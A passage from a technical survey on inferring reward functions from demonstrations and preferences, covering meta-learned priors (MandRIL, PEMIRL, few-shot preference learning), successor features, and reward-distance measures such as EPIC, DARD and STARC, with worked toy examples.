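| Hidden task | Reward, dynamics or both | What the demonstrator is trying to do | The demonstrator's reward |
| Evidence | The agent's own trials, with rewards | One demonstration | A demonstration or a few preferences |
| Output | A policy | A policy | A reward to optimise anew |

All three inner-loop designs from meta reinforcement learning have a counterpart in reward inference. A recurrent network can read a demonstration and output a reward. A MAML-style learner can start from a reward network that needs only a few gradient steps to fit a new demonstration. A hidden-variable learner can infer a distribution over rewards. MandRIL follows the MAML design, while PEMIRL follows the hidden-variable one.

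The two-button environment shows how much this could help. Suppose that in earlier tasks 95% of people cared about which room they reached and 5% disliked pressing the Left button. A new person presses Right, which fits both explanations equally well, so the probabilities stay at 95% and 5%. The learner returns a reward for reaching room R. After the electrician swaps the wires, an agent that plans with this reward presses Left, with an expected regret of 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. A one-shot imitator trained only on the original wiring presses Right, with an expected regret of 0.855.

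The imitator could also learn to press Left if its training paired demonstrations under one wiring with correct actions under the other. But it would need such examples for every kind of change it might face. An agent with the right reward only has to learn how the new environment works.

### Why a wrong guess stays hidden

The inferred reward is wrong for the 5% who dislike the Left button, and the analogy with meta reinforcement learning fails in their case. A meta-trained agent usually receives the true reward in the new task, so it would press Left once, lose 0.9 points, and press Right from then on. A reward learner doesn't receive the true reward, so its agent keeps pressing Left, which takes it to room R and earns the maximum learned reward. After 100 episodes this agent has lost 90 points, compared with 0.9 for the meta-trained agent.

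This feedback is central to meta reinforcement learning. Beck and colleagues include the last reward among the agent's observations because the agent cannot otherwise learn what the task rewards. They also describe methods for agents that receive no reward in the new task, such as a robot cook whose maker can afford sensors for scratches and water damage in a laboratory but not in every customer's kitchen. Those methods assume that the agent doesn't need the reward to identify the task and that only the dynamics vary, so they don't cover the case that matters for reward inference, where the goal is unknown.

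Without feedback, the designs also lose their protection against unfamiliar tasks. MAML can keep following the gradient of the true return until the policy improves. The equivalent steps in reward inference only improve the fit to the demonstration, which both explanations of the button press already fit perfectly. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that when a task comes from outside the training distribution, VariBAD's inference will be wrong and its policy may not be able to use the result. They suggest that bad decoder predictions could signal such a task. A reward learner could likewise check its predictions of the next state or the demonstrator's next action, but it has no true rewards to compare with its predicted rewards.

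### Varying the goals or the environments

What a meta-trained learner can transfer depends on what varied during training. Training on "many tasks" can mean many goals in one environment or one goal in many environments, and these prepare the learner for different kinds of transfer.

| What varies in training | What the learner practises | Transfer it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Working out the goal from evidence | New goals in the same environment |
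| Environments | Pursuing one goal under different dynamics | The same goal in new environments |
| Both, with the evidence from one environment and the test in another | Working out a goal in one place and pursuing it elsewhere | A reward learned in a source and used in a target |

Standard tests mostly cover the first two rows. Zintgraf and colleagues used four kinds of simulated robot task. Three varied the direction or speed at which the robot should run, and the fourth varied the robot's physical parameters.

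Training of the third kind matters because the outer loop can only correct mistakes that affect its score. If every training task uses the original wiring, a learner that always infers "dislikes the Left button" does as well as one that always infers "wants room R", because both inferences lead the agent to press Right. If the outer loop tests each inferred reward under the swapped wiring, the wrong inference lowers the score by 0.9 points, so training can teach the learner which explanation is usually correct. These tests require true rewards or further demonstrations in the second environment, but only during training. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule for choosing environments could help decide which ones to include.

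Even training on varied goals and environments does not guarantee good performance on a new combination of the two, as Gui and colleagues found with running robots.

### Rewards that teach new agents

Meta-learning can also produce a reward directly, by searching for one that helps new agents learn. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng and colleagues start each inner loop with a random policy and train it on a learned reward over a "lifetime" of many episodes. The outer loop adjusts the learned reward so that the next agent collects more true reward over its lifetime. The learned reward is therefore optimized for relearning, the test that many of McKinney and colleagues' rewards failed.

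In one gridworld, the agent could collect three objects whose true values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged the agent from taking B and encouraged it to try A and C in the first episodes, then to keep returning to whichever was better. A harder version had over 3 billion possible states, and the agent had to fetch a key before it could open a box. Agents trained on the true reward alone never learned to open one, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy the researchers could design by hand.

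They then reversed the actions, so that left meant right and up meant down, much like the swapped buttons. The learned reward still trained new agents well, because it scored changes in state, not the actions that caused them. Policies from RL² and MAML did badly, because they had learned the original effect of each action. The same reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. When nothing changed, however, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its policy had already learned to navigate the grid, while agents trained on the reward had to learn this from the beginning.

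This is good evidence that rewards can still work after a change of dynamics that makes policies fail, but only indirect evidence about inferred rewards. To favour the better object, the learned reward must respond to the true values that the agent finds in its current lifetime. Performance fell sharply when the reward had no access to the agent's history. The learned reward also doesn't describe what anyone wants. In a version where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, it began to penalise the agent for taking the better object a few episodes before the swap, so that the agent would adapt faster. Such a reward is useful for training, but it would mislead an engineer who read it as a statement of the goal.

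Later work also depends on true feedback. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), new agents had only 4,000 steps to learn each task. Agents trained with meta-learned components succeeded more often than agents trained on detailed, hand-designed rewards. The meta-learned components still relied on true feedback in the new tasks, though only on a signal of success.

### Reading a reward off one demonstration

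Another approach does most of the work before the learner sees any reward or demonstration. *Successor features* separate what a policy will bring about from how much it is worth. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, with weights w. For each action and policy, the agent learns the discounted total of every feature that it can expect to collect, written ψ. The expected return is then a simple product:

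Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

On the warehouse floor, the features might be "reached the dock" and "entered the puddle". The straight route has totals of 0.81 and 0.9, and the detour has 0.656 and 0. With weights of 10 and −4, the returns are 4.5 and 6.56, as before. If the puddle's weight changes to −1, the straight route returns 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2 and becomes the better choice. The agent can work this out without new training by choosing the action with the highest return among its stored policies.

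The same totals let a learner infer rewards from a demonstration. If the dock is worth 10, the puddle has a penalty of p, and a demonstrator who plans perfectly takes the detour, then 8.1 − 0.9p must be below 6.56, so p must be more than about 1.71. This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas ordinary IRL has to plan again for each reward it considers. The exact penalty is still ambiguous, because every value above about 1.71 fits the demonstration equally well.

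*Forward-backward models* don't need anyone to choose the features. They learn how much time an agent will spend in each state under each of a large family of policies, using a fixed set of exploratory data without rewards. A list of numbers, z, identifies both a task and a policy for it. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) studies how to infer z from demonstrations by searching for the value whose policy best matches the demonstrator's behavior. The same pretrained model can therefore be used for many demonstrators.

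These models handle a change of dynamics less well than an ordinary learned reward does. When a shelf blocks the short detour, the weights of 10 and −4 are still correct, but the stored total of 0.656 is wrong. The longer detour has a total of 0.531. A robot that combines the right weights with the old totals would still head for the shelf. To benefit from the transferred reward, it has to relearn the totals or correct them.

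Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, propose such a correction. They assume that the transition probabilities, like the reward, are a weighted sum of known features. The weights might represent friction or the strength of the wind. The model learns a table of totals τ, and the expected return becomes

Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

where p holds the weights for the dynamics and w those for the reward. If the agent learned τ under different dynamics, the formula is exact only for the first move. Nikulski and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, with a term that grows with the distance between the old and new dynamics and vanishes when they match.

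The model was tested on a grid with combinations of reward and dynamics that were absent from its training. The figures below are for policy accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Robust successor features, both varied in training | 93.6% |
| Same model, only the dynamics varied | 91.3% |
| Same model, only the reward varied | 86.8% |
| Earlier successor-feature method | 86.7% |

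Training on varied dynamics accounted for most of the improvement, and varying the rewards as well added another 2.3 percentage points. These figures don't measure regret. The agent received the correct weights for the reward and the dynamics, so the experiment tested whether it could use a reward in a new environment, but not whether it could infer one.

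## Learning a prior over rewards from earlier tasks

One demonstration usually fits many rewards, but some of those rewards are much more common among people than others. A learner that has seen enough earlier tasks can estimate how common each one is. It can then combine this estimate, called a *prior*, with the new demonstration using Bayes' rule:

P(reward | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | reward) × P(reward)

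When two rewards explain the demonstration equally well, the prior decides between them.

In the earlier example with a goal worth 10 points, short trips left the step cost uncertain, and a learner that estimated it at 0.3 instead of the true value of 1 sent the robot on a 20-step trip that lost 10 points. If earlier users had step costs near 1, a learner with a prior based on those users would correctly keep the robot where it was. But if a new user's step cost really is 0.3, the trip is worth 4 points to them, and the learner would still keep the robot in place and assign a high probability to that being what the user wants.

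Suppose that 99% of users have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0.3. The learner's average regret on a 20-step trip is 0.04 points, compared with 9.9 for a learner that always assumes 0.3. All of that regret falls on the users with the lower cost, and how easily they can correct the learner depends on where they give demonstrations. If their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, they would need to demonstrate about 2,000 four-step trips to make the two costs equally likely, because nearly everyone makes such short trips, whatever their cost. Three 12-step trips would raise the probability of the lower cost to about 86%, which is enough for the robot to make the 20-step trip.

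### Estimating the prior and the rewards together

Often the learner has only demonstrations of earlier tasks from which to learn its prior. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) infer the prior and the individual rewards at the same time. In their hierarchical model, each task's reward comes from a population of rewards, and the learner is uncertain about both the population and the individual rewards. If the first twenty people all take detours around puddles, the learner concludes that most people dislike puddles and expects the twenty-first to dislike them too.

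They tested the idea in random environments, with a different reward and one 50-step demonstration for each task. The learner's policies improved as it trained on more tasks. A model that assumed a single shared reward got slowly worse as tasks were added, because the people demonstrating them had different goals.

Calculating all these probabilities takes too long in most environments. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a shortcut. They fit a separate reward to each task with the maximum-entropy model, but add a penalty for straying from the average:

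penalty = (λ/2) × ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

Here θᵢ is the list of reward weights for task i, and θ̄ is the average of these weights over all tasks. The penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the curve narrower.

The test environment was a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator wanted silver, one wanted gold and one wanted both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations from two of them and between 1 and 100 from the third. Two demonstrations from the third demonstrator were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. Without the other two demonstrators' data, the learner needed at least 50 even in its best run.

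The strength of the prior, λ, mattered when data were scarce. A λ of 0.1 worked best. Results varied a lot between runs when λ was 0.01 or 1, and the higher value probably tied the new reward too closely to the others. By 20 demonstrations, all three values worked well because the new evidence outweighed the prior.

This is good evidence that a prior can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but not that rewards transfer to a new environment. All three people used the same grid, and the learner stored a separate reward for each square, so those rewards would have been useless on a grid with the gold somewhere else.

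### MandRIL: a starting point for new rewards

A reward function that works from images can recognise gold wherever it is, but it needs a neural network, and the penalty above suits networks poorly. As Gleave and Habryka point out, a small change in some of a network's weights can alter the reward drastically, while a large change in others does almost nothing. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) introduced MandRIL, which instead applies MAML to reward inference. It searches for network weights from which a few steps of ordinary IRL lead to a good reward.

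Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick some earlier tasks, and split the demonstrations of each into a training set and a held-out set.
2. For each task, start from the shared weights θ and work out how often a noisy demonstrator with that reward would visit each state. Compare this with the training demonstrations, and adjust the weights to raise the reward of states that the real demonstrator visited more often and lower it for the others. This inner step gives the task its own weights, φ.
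3. Measure how well the reward with weights φ explains the held-out demonstrations.
4. Change θ so that the same inner step would have explained them better.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

Σ L_held-out(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

where the sum is over tasks, α is the size of the inner step, and L is the IRL loss, which is lower when the demonstrations are more probable. For a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes up to 20 steps on the few demonstrations it has.

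A shared starting point acts like a prior, as an example with a one-number reward shows. Suppose the starting point is a step cost of 1, the new demonstrations alone imply a cost of 0.2, and the loss is the squared distance from 0.2. If each update covers a quarter of the remaining distance, the learner reaches 0.8 after one update and 0.65 after two. Each result is a weighted average of the old value and the new evidence, as Bayes' rule gives with a Gaussian prior centred on 1. Making more updates is like using a weaker prior, and after 20 the starting point has almost no influence. Xu and colleagues note that the match with a Gaussian prior is exact only for simple losses like this one and is rough for deep networks.

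### Rearranged objects and unfamiliar houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on overhead maps, giving the reward network only the image. Each task used three video game objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the demonstrator also preferred dirt to grass. The learner saw demonstrations on one map and had to produce a reward for a second map with the same objects in different places, so a network that had memorised the demonstrated route would fail.

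MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the other methods mostly fitted the first map and failed on the second. With about 20 demonstrations, a network trained from scratch did as well as MandRIL. MandRIL also outperformed the other methods with objects that had never appeared in training, although the objects' role in the task was unchanged.

A simpler approach, training one network on all the earlier tasks together and then adjusting it to the new one, did worse than starting from random weights. A likely reason is that each object had been an obstacle about twice as often as a goal, so the average reward would steer the agent away from every object, including the new goal.

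The other test used simulated houses, where the network had to interpret first-person views. Some tasks were to go to an object or room, and others were to pick something up and take it elsewhere. The learner received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates in houses outside the training set.

| Method | Navigation | Pick and place | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 12.0% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
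| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 89.7% | 38.3% | 73.3% |
| IRL from scratch | 89.9% | 48.1% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 91.0% | 56.3% | 82.6% |
| MandRIL before seeing the demonstrations | 34.6% | 4.3% | 25.3% |

MandRIL's overall figure looks too high. Judging from the other rows, about 68% of the tasks were navigation, and with that mix MandRIL's two scores average about 80%. Its lead over learning from scratch is probably closer to 3 points than 6. Nearly all the benefit was in the harder tasks, since IRL from scratch could already handle navigation.

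The five demonstrations came from the house where the agent was then tested, so this experiment shows that a *prior* can transfer to a new house. The test with rearranged objects shows that a *reward* learned using a prior can transfer to a new layout.

### PEMIRL: one demonstration, then a change of dynamics

MandRIL must calculate a demonstrator's whole policy at every training step, so it needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Adversarial IRL has neither requirement, but an early attempt to combine it with meta-learning performed poorly. Gleave and Habryka used a driving task with a flag at each end, one worth 100 points and the other −100. When the good flag could be at either end, adversarial IRL did not reliably learn the task even from 100 demonstrations, so the outer loop had no useful results to learn from. New policies trained on the finished rewards also failed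 from most starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward had done well.

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) had more success with PEMIRL, which treats the task as a hidden variable. One network infers a *context variable*, m, from a demonstration. m is a short list of numbers that represents the task. The reward and the policy both take m as an extra input, so one reward network can serve every task. Nobody has to label the training demonstrations or sort them by task.

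Nothing in ordinary adversarial training would force the reward network to use m. It could ignore m and learn one compromise reward for all the tasks. Yu and colleagues prevent this by also maximising the *mutual information* between m and the routes that the reward leads to:

I(m; route) = average of [log P(m | route) − log P(m)]

The mutual information measures how much a route reveals about m. If two goals are equally likely and every route makes clear which one the agent was pursuing, the mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. If the reward does not depend on m, the routes reveal nothing about m and the mutual information is zero. In practice, the policy acts on some value of m, the inference network estimates that value from the route, and training adjusts the reward to make the value easier to recover.

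As in adversarial IRL, the reward network has two parts, a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term, but here both also depend on m. The learner infers m from one demonstration of a new task, and a new policy can then train on the resulting reward.

Yu and colleagues then repeated Fu and colleagues' tests, which change the dynamics after the demonstration by moving a barrier in a maze or disabling an ant. The maze demonstration reached a new goal, and the ant demonstration showed whether to walk forwards or backwards. The table gives the average true return.

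| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot imitation policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's own policy, without retraining | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on a reward from adversarial IRL | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Before the barrier in the maze moved, one-shot imitation did slightly better than PEMIRL, with a return of −6.7 against −7.4. The learned reward helped only when the environment changed. The mutual-information term was essential, since removing it in a separate comparison on the changed maze lowered the return from −14.1 to −39.2.

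The maze result is stronger than the ant result. The maze experiments used 100 training goals and 30 different test goals, so the learner had to infer an unfamiliar goal. The ant had only two possible tasks, moving forwards or backwards, so the learner only had to identify which one was being demonstrated. The ant's score was also only 46% of the expert's.

PEMIRL learned from earlier tasks what goals people might have, but its ability to handle a moved barrier came from restricting rewards to depend only on the state. The training tasks did not provide that ability because they all had the same dynamics. If the demonstrator had also cared about actions, the state-only reward would have been wrong, and training on more goals in the same maze would not have corrected it.

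*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) later extended the same idea to large groups of agents, where each agent's reward also depends on what the others do.

### Learning a new person's preferences from a few comparisons

Priors can reduce the need for comparisons as well as demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used MAML to find a starting point for a reward network that learns from pairwise choices. They trained it on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window, and tested it on six others. With one-twentieth of the comparisons an earlier method used, robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the new tasks. The comparisons in this test came from the true reward, but needing fewer of them also made it practical to ask real people, who can answer about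 a hundred questions but not tens of thousands.

The prior was a hindrance in a task where a robot had to shut a door. The robot could do this by slamming its arm into the door, and the earlier method made reasonable progress that way. Hejna and Sadigh's reward favoured grasping the handle first, which had been useful in other tasks but was unnecessary here. They expect that training a reward from scratch would work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

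With language models, the new "task" is often a new user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user a reward that is a weighted sum of shared base rewards:

R_user(question, answer) = w₁φ₁(question, answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(question, answer)

The outer loop learns both the base rewards φ and the starting values of the weights w. When a new user arrives, φ stays fixed and the user's few choices adjust only w. The paper reports that this consistently beats earlier methods of personalising a reward model.

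They also give more influence in training to users whose preferences are hard for the model to learn. For example, suppose 95% of users prefer short answers, with a weight of 1 on brevity, and 5% prefer long ones, with a weight of −1. A learner trained only to minimise average squared error would start at 0.9. If a few choices move the weight halfway to its true value, the learned weight for someone who prefers long answers would be −0.05, which is barely a preference. Starting at 0 would instead give −0.5 for this person and 0.5 for a typical user. Both rewards would then favour the right kind of answer, though the typical user's would be less accurate than before.

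*FSPO* (2025) also treats each user as a task, but it puts the user's earlier choices into a language model's prompt and trains the model to answer accordingly. The reward is implicit in the policy, so an engineer can't easily extract it and use it to train another agent.

### Learning from related tasks without visiting them

PEMIRL trains by acting in the environments of all the earlier tasks, which can be impractical. For example, a company may have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but be unable to send a new robot to each one. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses recordings from related tasks and lets the robot practise only on the new one.

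Their reward has two parts. The first is a discriminator that receives a demonstration and a single step of behaviour, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would have taken that step. Steps recorded in other tasks serve as negative examples, so the discriminator learns what distinguishes one task from another. The second part estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that an expert would visit and rewards it for getting closer, which gives it some guidance after a mistake.

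Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time, compared with at most 40.7% for policies trained to copy the same recordings and 11.0% for PEMIRL. The researchers attribute PEMIRL's score to the fixed amount of training, much of which went to learning the earlier tasks. Meta-learning can therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs only one new task, but the comparison doesn't measure how good PEMIRL's rewards would be with full training.

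The new method is less suited to transfer than one would expect from its success rate. It learns its reward alongside the policy in the new task's environment, and its distance estimate depends on what the robot can do there. Liu and Zhang varied the positions of objects and of the robot, but they did not test a frozen reward under different dynamics. In one comparison, they used a discriminator trained in advance on recordings alone, but the policy learned to exploit it and so succeeded only 14.6% of the time.

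### Training on rewards that are already known

The prior is easier to learn if the training data includes the rewards from earlier tasks. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. The network takes a few trajectories and a state and predicts that state's reward, without any model of how people plan.

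This lets it learn from behaviour that ordinary IRL could not learn from. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and take it to a target, but the demonstrator only reached towards the target without touching the object. On a scale where 1 means reaching the target, policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward. The copied policies and single-task adversarial IRL scored zero or below. The network could infer the reward from the gestures because its 1,280 training tasks had paired the same kind of gesture with rewards. With a different kind of misleading demonstration, cutting the number of training tasks to 80 reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.50.

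Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average of all the rewards the person might have, weighted by probability. Maximising this average reward gives the highest expected return. In the two-button example, if 95% of people want room R and 5% dislike the Left button, the average reward is 0.95 for room R and −0.045 for pressing Left. After the swap, pressing Left returns −0.045 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.81, while pressing Right returns 0. The agent therefore presses Left, as it does when it uses only the most likely reward.

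The method failed when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go. The inferred reward was then sometimes too high in certain states, and the policy exploited the error, as with the overrated corner in the warehouse. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest labelling more of the states that the policy visits, which is easy in a simulator but harder when only a person can judge the reward.

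Pretrained models are another source of knowledge about what people want. Vision-language models learn to relate images to text, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe a growing body of robotics research that uses them, or feedback from other large models, to turn a written instruction into a reward. The instruction states a goal that would otherwise have to be inferred from a demonstration. GIFT, the system that related modelling clay to a paintbrush, uses the same kind of knowledge to interpret demonstrations. This knowledge comes from a much wider range of situations than a hundred mazes, but GIFT's success at recognising relevant objects doesn't show that a robot can safely maximise its scores.

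### When earlier tasks have too little in common

A learned prior can help only if the tasks have something in common. Gleave and Habryka note that if the rewards are unrelated, no method can do better than learning each one separately. Even when tasks are related, the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. When Liu and Zhang increased the number of related tasks from two to four, robots got better at stacking blocks, but going from four to eight made no further difference. Extra tasks hardly helped with pulling a lever.

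The prior must also be able to represent what the tasks share. Suppose half of all users have a step cost of 0.2 and half have a cost of 1.8. A user who makes a 12-step trip to the 10-point goal clearly belongs to the first group, so a learner whose prior includes both groups infers a cost of 0.2. A Gaussian prior with the same mean and spread, restricted to positive costs, puts most of its weight on values in between. After the same trip, its average estimate is about 0.47, so the robot would turn down a 30-step trip that is worth 4 points to this user. A hidden task variable like PEMIRL's could in principle represent the two groups separately.

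### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

Xu and colleagues assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and Schwarzer and colleagues' proof depends on the same assumption. The successful tests mostly satisfy it. Even MandRIL's tests with unfamiliar objects departed from it only mildly, because every task still consisted of reaching one object and avoiding two others.

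A company that trains its warehouse robots on healthy adults' preferences and then sells them to hospitals would depart from it much further. Patients might care far more about noise or sudden movements, and one demonstration may not reveal this. The mistake would remain if the reward were frozen, but could be corrected with continued feedback, as in Hejna and Sadigh's method.

A correct prior can fail too, because it only describes what is common among users. The user with a step cost of 0.3 may come from the same population the learner trained on. More data about other users makes the learner's estimate of the average more accurate, but no better for this person.

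### When the earlier rewards were ambiguous too

People who argue for learned priors often assume that the learner knows the true rewards in the earlier tasks. If it inferred them from behaviour in one environment, they are as ambiguous as the new task's reward. In the step-cost example, the learner could have found that costs are near 1 only by watching longer trips. If everyone had stayed within four steps of the goal, watching a thousand users would have revealed little more than watching the first, which showed only that the cost is below 2.5.

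The two-button environment makes this exact. Suppose that everyone either wants room R or dislikes the Left button, and let p be the unknown share who want room R. Under the original wiring, a noisy demonstrator of either type presses Right about 71% of the time, so across the population

P(Right) = 0.71p + 0.71(1 − p) = 0.71

The share p cancels out, so even a million demonstrations from a million people would leave the learner's estimate of p unchanged. If that estimate was 50%, the learner has no basis for choosing a button after the swap, and its expected regret is 0.45, the same as with no earlier tasks.

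MandRIL's held-out demonstrations don't help if they come from the same wiring. Adding people with other goals, such as reaching room L, doesn't help either, because disliking the Right button would produce the same behaviour. The learner may then consistently pick one explanation for reasons unrelated to people, such as its network architecture, and the result would look just like a well-founded prior.

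Changing the wiring for some of the earlier people would solve it. After the swap, those who want room R usually press Left, while those who dislike the Left button still usually press Right, so

P(Left) = 0.71p + 0.29(1 − p) = 0.29 + 0.42p

If 95% of people want room R, about 69% will press Left, compared with 50% if the population is evenly divided. A hundred people would normally be enough to tell these cases apart. The learner doesn't have to see the same person under both wirings, as long as the groups seen under each are alike. If a new person then presses Right under the original wiring, the learner can still conclude with 95% confidence that they want room R.

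A prior can add this to the methods that watch one person in several environments, but only if the groups are comparable. If the buildings with swapped wiring also have older buttons that are more likely to give a shock, more of the people there will dislike pressing them, and the learner's estimate will be wrong for everyone else. This difficulty doesn't arise if the earlier rewards are known. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a designer could recover missing rewards with IRL, but doing so would bring the ambiguity back.

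## Checking a reward and acting when several still fit

A prior from earlier tasks makes some rewards more likely than others, but it rarely leaves only one. A designer who still has to use the learned reward can check it first, and can make the agent account for all the rewards that still fit the data.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the obvious way to check a learned reward, training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, can mislead. The policy may do badly because of the training algorithm, or do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

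They propose comparing the learned reward directly with a trusted one, using a distance called EPIC that ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. The first step removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, R(s, a, s′) falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen mixture of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

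distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In one small grid, two rewards at a distance of 0.27 had the same best route when every move worked. When moves could slip, the best route under one of them carried a larger penalty but stayed further from a cliff. Watching the agent only when every move worked would not have revealed this difference.

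Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

under any dynamics, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes some transition more often than the chosen mixture contains it. The guarantee is very loose. With a uniform mixture on a floor of 12 squares and 4 moves, K can be as high as 576. If γ is 0.9 and ‖R‖ is 1, the distance must be below about 0.00001 to guarantee a regret below 1 point.

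In practice, much larger distances were informative. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards in a maze, then trained new policies on them in the same maze and in a version with the wall moved. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on two mixtures of transitions, and the new policies' returns under the true reward.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
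|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distances measured in the original maze correctly predicted which rewards would work after the wall moved. The state-only reward failed even in the original maze, although Fu and colleagues had reported success with the same method on this task. The policy trained alongside it scored −5.4, so judging the reward by that policy would have hidden the failure.

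Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the distance measure fail. It matches the true reward except at one spot on the far side of the wall, which it rewards more than the goal. The distance computed from random movement is tiny because such movement rarely reaches that spot, but a policy trained on Mirage goes straight there. The mixture that included expert moves exposed the fault because it contained paths that got past the wall and then wandered.

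### Which dynamics to use in the comparison

EPIC pairs states at random, so many of the transitions it scores are impossible, such as a jump across the warehouse. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because they are so unlike the training data. The paper proposes DARD, which draws next states from the environment's dynamics when it removes the shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from a sample that contains few of the possible transitions.

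In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise both measures. DARD has no proven bound on regret, and EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward values, not on how much return an agent can gain or lose. Suppose two rewards both give a million points for a transition that the dynamics rule out, and disagree about everything else. Their EPIC distance is close to zero, yet an agent that optimises one may get none of the return available under the other.

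STARC is a family of distances that also ignore S′-redistribution, the movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the return that a fixed policy, such as random movement, would collect from s. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that

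regret ≤ U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance

for some constant U, even if the agent only improves on one policy without reaching the best. They also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst regret that could result. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret in that environment.

On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were much less reliable on a simulated robot arm with continuous states. They ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but gave a distance of 0.90 to one that differed from the original only by shaping, although the true distance is zero. In large environments, such estimates may help researchers choose between rewards, but they can't yet be used to certify one.

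The two-button environment shows how the measures handle new dynamics. The learned reward gives 0 for pressing Right and −0.9 for pressing Left, which works until an electrician swaps the wires. The table gives this reward's distance from the true reward, with the STARC distance halved so that all three measures have a maximum of 1. EPIC weights every state and button equally, while the other two measures count only the moves possible under each wiring.

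| Measure | Original wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 |

EPIC's distance is large even if the designer will never change the wiring. The other two distances are accurate for the wiring used to calculate them, but a distance of 0 under one wiring does not guarantee a small distance under the other. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work, so the designer must at least be able to sample from them.

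### Tests without the true reward

All these distances require a reference reward, but a designer who had the true reward would use it directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a reference from an unusually large dataset and comparing it with rewards learned from less data. If that isn't possible, a designer could learn rewards by several methods and trust the largest group that agree. But if all the methods used data from the original wiring, the learned rewards could all favor pressing Right for the same wrong reason.

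McKinney and colleagues' relearning test, which trains a new policy on the learned reward, can be run without a reference reward if people can judge the new policy's behaviour. But it only checks the reward in the environments where someone runs the test.

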